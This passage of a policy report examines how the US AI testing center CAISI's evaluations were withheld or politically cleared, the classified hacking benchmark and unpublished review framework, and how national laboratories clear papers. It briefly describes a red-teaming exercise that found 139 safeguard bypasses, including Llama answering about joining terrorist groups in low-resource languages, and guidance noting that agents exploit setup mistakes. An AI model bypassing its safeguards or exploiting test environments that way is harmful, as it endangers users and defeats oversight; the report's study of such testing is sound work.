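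Some of the rest reached the public in other ways, such as the companies' September 2025 accounts of flaws that CAISI had found. There can also be good reasons to publish only a small share. Some tests were of models that hadn't been released, and others may have been too small or inconclusive to be worth a report. But NIST hasn't broken the total down, so outsiders can't tell how many of the unpublished evaluations had results worth knowing.

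### Why the published ones are Chinese

Three explanations are plausible: confidentiality, ease of access and instructions from above.

Confidentiality surely explains why many details about American models stay private. American developers give CAISI unreleased models under agreements that probably restrict publication, while CAISI has no such obligation to DeepSeek. But confidentiality doesn't explain the whole pattern. CAISI's predecessor published named assessments of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 under agreements with their developers, and CAISI still publishes scores for named American models when it uses them for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report gives Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench as 57.2%, nearly three times GLM-5.2's. CAISI got that score from a version the public can't use, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. A developer may not mind this sort of disclosure, since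 its model scores higher.

Open-weight models are easier to access. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it never had to send private test questions to Z.ai. But CAISI can also test a released American model without a special agreement, because anyone can buy access to one. The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 before its developer was due to release the weights, although its hosting limited them to a few tests.

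Policy direction explains more of what CAISI publishes. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directs CAISI to research frontier models from China and publish its evaluations of them. NIST cited that instruction when it released the first DeepSeek assessment. The plan stresses collaboration with American developers. Because CAISI has a small staff, it will naturally start with the work the president has told it to publish.

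OpenAI's gpt-oss is an American open-weight model, so CAISI could download it without an agreement, as it did with DeepSeek's models, and had no obvious secrets to protect. CAISI used gpt-oss for comparison in 2025 but doesn't appear to have published an assessment of it. Access and confidentiality don't easily explain why CAISI treated the two companies' models differently, so policy is the likeliest reason. Other possible reasons are that gpt-oss was weaker than the best closed models and that CAISI didn't want to irritate OpenAI, whose unreleased models it also tests. A critical, stand-alone assessment of an American open-weight model would be good evidence that policy matters less than it seems to.

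## Political clearance and withheld reports in the United States

CAISI concentrates on Chinese models partly because the president directed it to in a published plan. Officials have also held back, removed or halted work at NIST and CAISI without publishing any instruction. These are cases of political clearance, in which appointed officials or the White House, rather than scientific or security reviewers, decide whether a publication may go out. They are known mostly from news reports that cite anonymous sources. The earliest known case began under President Biden.

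### The red-teaming report of October 2024

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI products misbehave. NIST ran the exercise with the company Humane Intelligence at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and computer security. The targets included Meta's open-weight Llama model, Anote's platform for building AI models, Synthesia's video avatar software, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco now owns. Company representatives attended.

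The teams used NIST AI 600-1, a 2024 document on the risks of generative AI, to judge how well the products resisted misuse, such as spreading disinformation, leaking private data or encouraging unhealthy emotional bonds with a chatbot. The exercise therefore tested NIST's own document as well as the products.

The teams found 139 new ways to get around the products' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when researchers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products revealed personal data or gave advice on cyberattacks. Some of NIST's risk categories were also too vague to use.

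NIST never published the finished report. WIRED first reported this in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarised the story. A participant then confirmed the main fact in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short post on a Williams College website. The participant describes the report as one "we wrote" and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025.

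The reason is less certain. Several anonymous people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and that NIST had held back several other AI documents for the same reason. The titles of those documents don't appear to be public. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. One anonymous participant suspected that the reason was the new administration's hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had lost interest in this kind of risk and now cared mainly about AI that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

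There may be an innocent explanation. The report criticised a NIST document, which may have made the people who had to approve it reluctant to do so. NIST's internal review can also be slow, but that would explain a delay of months, and almost two years had passed by November 2026, when AP was writing about CAISI's independence. The risk of helping attackers doesn't explain the delay either. The companies had sent people to the exercise, so they had an early chance to learn of the weaknesses, and NIST could have removed the working prompts and published the rest.

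If WIRED's sources were right about the motive, nobody in the Trump administration needed to order a report withheld. Biden's appointees ran the Commerce Department until 20 January 2025. Officials who expected their new superiors to dislike a report could leave it unpublished, and their successors had no reason to publish it.

Suppression may have begun before Trump returned to office. A former NIST staffer told WIRED that getting such work out had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. The remark could refer to the whole Biden period or only to its last weeks, and the comparison is a strong claim to base on one unnamed person's recollection.

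### New instructions on wording

In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent the outside members of its AI research consortium a new agreement. It dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills NIST wanted, and asked members to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". In July Trump's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. The Decoder pointed out that the same plan called for red-teaming much like the exercise NIST had carried out in Arlington.

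An elected government is entitled to decide what its agencies study, so telling NIST to spend less time on misinformation is an ordinary use of political power. The instruction was also at least public. Hiding or rewriting results that NIST's scientists already have is different because it gives the public a false picture of the evidence.

In practice, decisions about what to test are hard to separate from decisions about what to publish. Testers usually look for the risks on their list. If "misinformation" is removed from the list, fewer people will test for it, and nobody will have to suppress a finding about it. The new instructions also made the Arlington report harder to publish, because its teams had tested products for disinformation using a framework that the White House had told NIST to rewrite.

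### The DeepSeek results that waited

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. A former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (August 2026) that CAISI tested R1 within a week, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to make a decision. CAISI published its first assessment of the model on 30 September 2025, more than eight months after R1's release.

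This account is stronger evidence than most of what is known about political clearance, because the author saw the events and wrote about them openly. The article isn't neutral, since it argues that CAISI should publish much more about Chinese models. There was also some reason to publish later, because the September report covered two newer DeepSeek models as well as R1 and so included work that CAISI could not have done in January.

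Still, the testing doesn't seem to have caused the delay. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. That study of hacking ability was smaller and preliminary, but it shows that officials can publish quickly when told to.

When the R1 assessment finally appeared, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to celebrate American dominance. So officials can delay even a welcome finding, simply because nobody with authority is willing to approve it. The assessment was published about ten weeks after the AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The timing may be a coincidence, but officials find it much easier to approve a document that the president has already asked for.

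### April to June 2026: a removal, a takedown and a halt

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director and held the post for four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House had asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Some officials, speaking anonymously, thought the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with the company, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk the month before.

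A former Anthropic employee overseeing tests of the company's models has an obvious conflict of interest, and Anthropic's competitors might well have complained. But if that were the objection, officials would probably have raised it before he started and considered whether he could recuse himself from those tests.

In May, CAISI announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the announcement soon disappeared from the web. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department gave no explanation. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. The removal accomplished little, because the trade press had already reported the agreements and the removal itself drew news coverage.

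In June the White House went further. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order Trump had signed the week before. The Journal attributed this to "people familiar with the matter". White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross on the record and described the president's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort", but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

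CAISI continued to evaluate models for the government during the publishing halt, according to the Journal's sources and two sources who spoke to Transformer. The public lost access to the results of this work, and Congress, which funds it, had to ask for results that would otherwise have been published online.

The Journal's account of the June halt doesn't fit well with some critics' worry that officials will mute CAISI's findings to please technology companies. The pressure came from officials who wanted model testing to give more weight to security. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was lobbying to preserve the center's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whoever was in charge of it. OpenAI had its own reasons for preferring CAISI, which gives developers private feedback and cannot block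 a release, whereas security officials might be less accommodating.

### What CAISI has published since

The halt was either short or incomplete. CAISI has published at least three model assessments since June: GLM-5.2 on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3 on 23 July, and GLM-5.3 later. It also issued draft guidance on measuring uplift in November. AP's statement that month that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad, although it may fairly describe how little came out that autumn.

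Nobody appears to have announced an end to the halt. Officials may have lifted it in July, granted exceptions, or applied it only to American models. The record contains little evidence for choosing between these explanations. All three assessments covered Chinese models, but so did every assessment that CAISI, in its present form, had published before June.

Someone relying only on CAISI's website would have noticed nothing unusual around the June halt. The gap between assessments that included the halt, from DeepSeek V4 Pro to GLM-5.2, was 77 days, while the first two gaps between CAISI's assessments were 73 and 140 days.

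The GLM-5.2 report also included hacking scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the most sensitive American models at the time. If security officials reviewed the report before publication, they evidently didn't consider such scores too dangerous to release, which makes it harder to see why every assessment had to stop.

The testing of Kimi K3 was a special case because UK AISI was a co-author. American officials could have refused to put CAISI's name on the work, but they had no authority over UK AISI, which could presumably have published its own results. Joint testing with another government may therefore give CAISI some protection from political clearance.

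One subject, censorship by Chinese models, does seem to have dropped out of CAISI's reports. Its two 2025 assessments tested whether Chinese models censored their answers or repeated the Chinese government's positions. CAISI's full GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, agent security and safeguards, but has no section on censorship. The Kimi K3 study was only about hacking. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had stopped publishing on this subject, and asked him to justify the changes at the center.

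The GLM-5.2 report's omission of censorship fits poorly with the administration's own policy. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion. They may have blocked the censorship results, or CAISI's small staff may have dropped the tests to finish sooner, since hacking had become the more urgent concern. The report does not explain the omission, though one sentence would have been enough.

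### Who gives CAISI its instructions

Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned on 20 July, between the releases of the GLM-5.2 report and the Kimi K3 study. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, wrote that a department official described the appointment as interim from the start, and that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, had reportedly been assessing candidates for the permanent post for weeks. Khanna's letter cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" Fall as well as Burns. That is plausible, but the department's accounts describe a resignation, and the evidence for a White House role is much stronger in Burns's removal.

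Raman, the presidentially appointed director of NIST, took over as the center's acting director. He also runs NIST, and without a permanent head the center has nobody whose main job is to argue for publishing its work.

In October The Information reported, citing a senior Commerce official, that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to manage CAISI jointly with him. The invitation came about six months earlier, before the June halt. CNA carried the report, along with the plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

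If the Commerce official was right, Secretary Lutnick, who was legally responsible for CAISI, had given Cairncross a role in running it by the time Cairncross told it to stop publishing. The halt would then look more like a manager's instruction than an outsider's seizure of control. But neither Lutnick nor the White House seems to have announced the arrangement when it began, so for six months a reader of CAISI's website would have had no reason to think that the National Cyber Director was helping to run it.

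The November report that CAISI's staff answer informally to the White House came from two former officials. AP granted them anonymity because they feared repercussions for people who still worked at the center. Their fear is some evidence of the atmosphere inside CAISI, though only as people who had left perceived it.

### How the methods differ

Deleting a page is a clumsy way to hide information because copies survive and reporters tend to treat the deletion as news. It works best on pages that few people have read.

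Delay is harder to detect, because every document takes time to review. Officials who delay a report can say, often truthfully, that they haven't decided whether to publish it. By the time they decide, newer models may have made the finding worthless, and they can drop the report on the reasonable ground that it's out of date. AI findings are unusually vulnerable to this. An eight-month delay would hardly matter to most measurement research, but CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about that far behind the best American models.

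A halt stops many reports at once, so more people know about it and someone is likely to disclose it. It may also leave an email or memo that a court or congressional committee could later demand.

Self-censorship leaves the least evidence, because staff who expect trouble can choose a safer subject, soften a sentence or decide not to submit a draft without an official refusing anything. The Arlington report became known because about 40 outsiders had taken part and some of them talked. If only NIST employees had done the work, the public might never have learned of the report. Removing a director after four days probably encourages self-censorship, whatever the reason for the removal, because it shows the remaining staff how little protection their jobs offer.

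### The case for coordination

The administration's public explanation has been brief, but the case for coordinating publication across the government is serious. Several agencies now test what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and CAISI may not know what the others know. A hacking score that looks harmless to CAISI staff could confirm something that an intelligence agency wants to keep from an adversary. It also makes some sense to pause publication while the government writes new testing rules and decides who will check such reports.

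Timing could also matter, because in June the government used export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 over a reported weakness in its safeguards. A CAISI paper on those safeguards published during that dispute could have pointed attackers to a weakness that Anthropic had not yet fixed.

AP reported that some people also argue that moving CAISI's officials closer to the president would give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer had reported that CAISI's tests seemed to count for little when the White House was deciding what to do about Mythos and Fable. CAISI could do more good if the president's advisers listened to it than if it published careful reports that they ignored.

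All this supports checking CAISI's reports for security problems, but not a general halt, since officials could have checked each report as it was finished. Protecting security can also easily turn into protecting the government's position. A report that contradicted the official account of Fable 5 would have been awkward for the administration even if it contained nothing useful to an attacker. A rule that the government should speak with one voice would stop that report as well as one that could help an attacker.

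### The critics' case

The critics AP quoted are mainly concerned with who makes the decisions. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the administration is framing model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thinks officials should publicly explain any decision with such large consequences for the public.

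Toh's argument is persuasive because the label affects what gets published. If security agencies are in charge of testing, secrecy becomes the default and somebody has to make a case for each release. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI was unlikely to continue sharing its findings if those agencies took more control. The July assessments show that this prediction was too pessimistic, at least in the short run.

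A less familiar, hawkish case for publishing may be more persuasive to the current administration. The Just Security article supports tough restrictions on Chinese AI companies and argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. Published test results would also give Commerce a technical basis for a ban and might help the ban survive a court challenge. On this view, the officials who withheld the R1 results were weakening their own policy.

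### Telling security review from political review

Outsiders can rarely know an official's motives, but four features of the decision help them tell a genuine security review from a political one: whether officials gave a written reason, how much they withheld, whether the decision expires, and who made it.

| Case | Written public reason | How much officials withheld | Time limit | Who decided |
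|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arlington red-teaming report | None | The whole report | None known | Unknown |
| DeepSeek R1 results, 2025 | None | All the results | None known; more than eight months in practice | Commerce Department leaders, according to Just Security |
| Announcement of testing agreements, May 2026 | None | The whole announcement | Reportedly tied to an unfinished executive order | White House officials, according to the Journal |
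| Model assessments, June 2026 | None | All assessments, though three came out later | Reportedly until agencies had carried out the order | Cairncross and others, according to the Journal |

Officials can explain in writing why they are withholding a report without revealing the secret. They can state, for example, that it contains a working attack on a product that its developer hasn't fixed, without naming the product or the attack. The rules on classified information already work roughly like this. President Obama's 2009 order requires officials who classify a document to identify themselves, give a reason and set a date or event for its release. It also forbids them to classify something to hide an error or avoid embarrassment. Officials who hold back an unclassified CAISI report by telephone have none of these obligations.

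The amount officials withhold is probably the best clue to their reasons. A security reviewer usually objects to particular passages. GAO, for instance, withheld the prompts and methods from its chatbot tests but published its main finding. The danger of any one assessment can't justify an order that covers all of them, whatever they contain. Such an order may still be reasonable in some cases, since an adversary can learn something sensitive by reading a series of individually harmless reports together, and a brief general pause may be sensible while officials set up a new review.

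The June halt was supposed to last only while agencies carried out the order, but no outsider could tell when they had finished. A fixed date would have been better, with a rule that CAISI could publish if nobody had raised a specific objection by then. Deadlines in coordinated disclosure work the same way.

Asking who decided is least helpful in the June case. Cairncross holds a security post, so he had a proper interest in what CAISI published about hacking. He is also a political appointee who, according to the Journal, was competing with other officials for control of model testing. One person can have both motives and may not be sure which is stronger. A career reviewer whose job doesn't depend on the outcome could make the security decision instead, and a political appointee who disagreed would have to overrule it in writing.

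Officials could satisfy all four tests and still act in bad faith, since a political appointee can cite national security to withhold any document. But they would have to put a false reason on record under their own names, and an inspector or judge could later compare it with the withheld report. Officials in the known cases did not take that risk. For the June halt, the only public record of the reason is a newspaper article based on anonymous people's recollections.

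## Findings from classified tests and the unpublished US testing framework

White House officials halted CAISI's reports in June 2026, while agencies were carrying out an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order required security agencies to build a secret test of how well AI models can hack, and to design a framework under which developers would show their models to the government before release. The White House finished the framework by the start of August and declined to publish it.

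### What changes when a test is classified

American officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. In a test of an AI model, they might classify the questions, the reasons for asking them, or the results. A separate law makes nuclear-weapons information secret.

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US military, writes 40 hacking tasks based on flaws in equipment the armed forces use. Anyone who read the tasks would learn about the flaws. If NSA chose those flaws because a rival state had been probing them, the choice would also reveal what the agency knows about that state. If an AI model solved 31 of the 40 tasks, its score would show how vulnerable the equipment is to anyone who has the model.

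Classified testing is also harder to organise. Only people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work may see the tasks, and they have to use approved computers. Testers can't send secret questions to a company's ordinary servers, so the developer has to provide a copy of the model that runs on a secure network. The developer's own engineers may not be allowed to read what their model did unless they have clearances.

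A report on a classified test is itself classified from the start, because anyone who draws on classified material must apply its secrecy marking to the new document. To tell the public anything, someone has to write a separate, unclassified summary. A reviewer checks the draft against the agency's rules on what must stay secret, and considers whether details that are harmless separately would reveal something when read together. The agency that classified the information normally decides whether to release the summary. If NSA supplied the tasks, NIST couldn't release the score on its own.

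The summary still needs the usual approvals for publication after a reviewer finds no secrets in it. The June order has no procedure for writing or approving unclassified summaries, so the general rules presumably apply, followed by any political clearance the White House requires.

Officials can usually still disclose that a test took place, give a broad rating and advise the people at risk. In the invented case, the NSA could announce that the model finds serious flaws in network equipment with little help, and that operators should install updates within days. The announcement could omit the 40 tasks and the score.

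On 3 December 2026, after a meeting with AI companies, the White House repeated the government's broad assessment that the companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA's account gives no evidence for the assessment, and it's unclear whether it was based on any classified work.

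Advice is easier to publish than test results. On 16 October NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten practices, written with help from CAISI, for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes several, such as using computers that staff discard after a single test, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit any mistake in the setup. NSA evidently will put its name on public guidance as long as it doesn't reveal how any particular model performed.

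A broad rating is much weaker evidence than a published score. A reader told only that a threat is not "immediate and widespread" has to trust the officials who made that judgment. UK AISI also keeps its hacking tasks private, but it publishes enough about its settings for other researchers to judge the design.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the work to the Treasury, the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) acting through NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA. They had 60 days and had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department through the head of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

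The order applies to "covered frontier models" but doesn't define them. The agencies must develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure advanced hacking ability and determine the threshold above which a model is covered. Only hacking ability counts, so a model would not be covered for being unusually good at helping someone make a nerve agent.

NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. In an analysis on its website, the Federation of American Scientists objected that this lets one person both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The order most clearly gives the director the power to set the standard, because the sentence assigning the decision comes right after the one about the threshold. But it doesn't name anyone else to judge individual models, so the federation's interpretation is probably right.

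Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. News reports usually shorten the timing to 30 days before release, which leaves out the possible gap between the release to partners and the release to the public. If a company planned to give its model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March, the government's access could start on 30 January, and the public might not get the model until April.

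The government's access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". These terms mainly protect the developer. They are separate from classification, which protects the government's own secrets, and different people can waive them. An official might conclude that a finding contains nothing classified but still be unable to publish it because the developer hasn't agreed.

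The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but has no similar provision for the public. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet released with the order, describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models". Employees who can't see the questions would find that difficult, so the government will probably run the test and tell the company the result.

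Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. It creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so outsiders can't rely on it to get test results.

### What is known about the framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework had been finished on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official's explanation for not releasing it: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

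Officials went through the framework the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Three sources told Axios that only companies taking part would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Even those companies may not have a copy. The White House didn't let people at an early-August meeting scan or photograph the document, so they have had to work largely from memory.

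That detail comes from an Axios *Scoop* (2026) published in September. Axios had reported more of the contents in another *Scoop* (2026) on 4 August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) relayed Politico's reporting on how companies had influenced the draft. The only official description comes from an index of withheld records, which the government produced in a lawsuit and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised.

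| Subject | What the reports describe | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The document | Seven pages, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026 | The government's index, through Bot Mutiny |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, with no clear definition of either | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| Open models | Excluded, with a statement that nothing in the framework restricts them after release | Unnamed sources, Axios |
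| Handling | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees may use the model | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| Reviewers | Officials from across the administration, with no single office in charge | Unnamed sources, Axios |
| Product testing | Developers may keep comparing versions of a model during development without interference | Politico, through Campus Technology |
| Incidents | No process for companies to report incidents to the public | Unnamed sources, Axios |

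Most of this account comes from anonymous people who saw the document briefly and may have had their own reasons to talk. Still, the reports agree on the main points, and the exclusion of open models fits the order's focus on access before release. The exclusion also means the framework wouldn't cover GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, although CAISI has been publishing assessments of models like these.

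The vague definition of a frontier model may be a problem for companies. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know a frontier model when they were making one. Large developers can ask the White House, but small ones not invited to the briefing have no document to consult. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that such companies would stay out of the framework because they knew too little about it.

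The government began testing models before it finished the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The government's index supports this, listing 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. Officials had therefore probably treated at least one model as covered more than a month before they finished the framework. The government withheld the partners' names, saying it had drawn them from the companies' confidential customer lists, so the developers seem to have proposed their own customers.

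### Is the framework itself classified?

The official's remark in August suggested that the framework was not classified. The June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Yet on 30 October, in its response to the lawsuit, the government withheld the framework partly as a national-security secret, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage".

The official may have been speaking loosely, or the document may contain a classified passage, such as the threshold for covered models. Or officials may have classified the document after August. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information permits this even after someone has requested a document, but a senior official must take part in or direct the decision.

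The White House shared a draft of the document with companies, which sent back proposed changes. This makes it less likely that the whole text was classified from the start. Officials can consult companies on classified drafts, but only through cleared staff and secure channels, and none of the reports mentions either. The ban on photographs is more consistent with classification, but it could equally have been meant to prevent leaks.

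### Reviews that nobody has to announce

CBS News reported that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose it in early September, when he called the process "productive".

His statement doesn't show what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. American officials don't appear to have published any findings. OpenAI itself told the public that Astra had reached the company's highest level of hacking risk, and UK AISI provided the independent account of the model's behaviour.

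Voluntary disclosure also lets companies choose which reviews to mention. A developer with a favourable result has good reason to publicise it. A developer that says nothing may have signed an agreement not to discuss its review, or may never have been reviewed. A public register of reviewed models, like the one UK AISI could keep, would remove much of this uncertainty even if it listed no scores.

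### The arguments for and against secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark, whose questions need the same protection as UK AISI's. A developer that knew the exact threshold could try to stay just below it, and rival governments could learn from a published benchmark which abilities worry American officials most. A columnist for Semafor argued that the reviews are valuable mainly because they give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for both attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

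The same columnist thought critics were wrong to fear that the government was hiding a serious safety process, because it didn't have much of one yet. That is plausible, since the framework is only seven pages long and its definitions are loose. But it's a poor reason to withhold the framework, since a rival would gain little from reading it.

Londoño (2026), an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that officials should withhold anything that would help an attacker. In a piece that Homeland Security Newswire reprinted as *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, he argued that they could do this with targeted restrictions while publishing the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it. If these stay unpublished, he wrote, people will suspect that companies were approved or rejected because of their political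 friends or enemies.

His suspicion has some basis, because the government had already used export controls against Anthropic's models. The order rules out licensing, but a company that saw this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private. Smaller developers had a more practical complaint. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes critics who told reporters that secrecy might let Washington decide who gets a head start.

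AI testing is often compared to car safety testing. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the data and set national standards, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out. Carmakers can know the test and design for it without undermining it, because a car built to survive that crash also protects people in similar ones. But a model trained on the test questions may have learned only the answers. The comparison therefore supports publishing the criteria, but is a much weaker reason to publish the questions.

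Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, goes further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), calling for regular checks against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Public benchmarks would work for many reliability tests, but not for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, whose questions have to stay secret.

The June order sensibly classified the benchmark but not the framework. Officials could publish who reviews a model, how long reviewers have, how they protect the model and what they may disclose afterwards, without giving attackers useful information. If a passage contains the secret threshold, officials could redact it.

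### Changes since October 2026

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its work includes reviewing how the government receives reports of hacks and other AI incidents, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026).

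Clayton said later that month that the force was considering making such reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Mandatory reports could fill part of the gap that Axios's sources described. But the process would help companies and federal agencies identify harms and coordinate their responses, and Clayton doesn't seem to have promised that the public would see the reports.

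The framework still appears to be unpublished. At the 3 December meeting, companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. CNA's account of the meeting mentions no commitment to publish what the auditors or committees find.

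## How a US national laboratory clears an AI paper for release

Scientists at a US national laboratory can't send a paper to a journal until someone has checked it for secrets, even if it has nothing to do with weapons. This system is much older than modern AI, and much of it is public. AI papers go through the same steps as other papers, and most probably pass easily. Review is harder when a paper deals with the information a model contains about nuclear weapons, because the law on that subject can apply to facts that came from outside the government.

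### From the author to the reviewers

Los Alamos National Laboratory advises staff, on a help page last updated in 2024, to submit for review anything that carries the laboratory's name. A physicist there who trained a neural network to predict how steel cracks would submit the paper before publishing it. The advice also covers work that a scientist began at the laboratory and finished after leaving, and work done at a university with a Los Alamos co-author, so a graduate student who has never visited the laboratory may have to wait for its reviewers.

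The physicist uses an online system called RASSTI, which handles scientific work meant for readers outside the laboratory. Templeton (2021) explains the form to staff screen by screen in *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles*. The physicist enters the title, the other authors and where she plans to publish. She also declares whether the work might be patentable, who paid for it, and whether it came from a cooperative research agreement with an outside partner. These answers matter most for work with companies. Publishing an invention before filing for a patent can forfeit the patent in many countries, and a sponsor's contract may give the sponsor the right to see the paper first.

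She also names two reviewers, a derivative classifier and her line manager, who must be different people. The network's source code goes through a separate system for inventions and software, so the paper may come out without the code readers need to repeat the work.

### The classification review

A derivative classifier has the training and written authority to decide whether a document contains known secrets. The classifier compares the paper with classification guides, which list the topics that officials have already ruled on. The role is called "derivative" because classifiers apply those rulings and don't choose what should be secret. The Department of Energy's *2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review Final Report* (2022) counted 128 guides. 88 of them covered 3,374 topics on ordinary national-security secrets, a count that excludes topics on nuclear weapons data.

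The derivative classifiers who review documents at Los Alamos need a high-level security clearance and a nomination from their manager, and must pass a test every two years (Sinkula, 2018, *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*). Almost all are senior scientists or engineers with expertise relevant to classified programmes. This could be a weakness for AI papers, because an expert on plutonium may not know how much a language model can reproduce from its training data. The handbook advises classifiers to decline to review a document if they lack the technical expertise to judge it.

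Classifiers also consider what a reader could infer from the paper. The paper on steel should pass, because officials presume that basic materials science is unclassified. But they presume that information about how materials behave under the conditions of a nuclear explosion is classified if it is mainly useful for designing weapons. If the physicist trained the same network on that kind of data, she might not be able to publish the results.

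Before public release, a paper in a potentially classified subject needs both a derivative classifier's approval and a review by the laboratory's Classification Office. Los Alamos National Laboratory exempts papers from the office's review only if they fall in a "designated unclassified subject area", a topic approved in advance as safe. Each approval covers only one laboratory, so the same AI paper might need a full review at one laboratory and not at another. For example, according to an old Los Alamos guide, the areas approved for the Livermore laboratory did not apply to Los Alamos staff.

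Other Energy Department sites have similar rules. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified* directs staff to a formal "Information Review" before they release anything to the public. At Oak Ridge, *Be sure public release items receive appropriate reviews*, a notice from the cleanup contractor UCOR, reminds employees that information already marked unclassified still needs another review before release.

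### Controlled information and the release number

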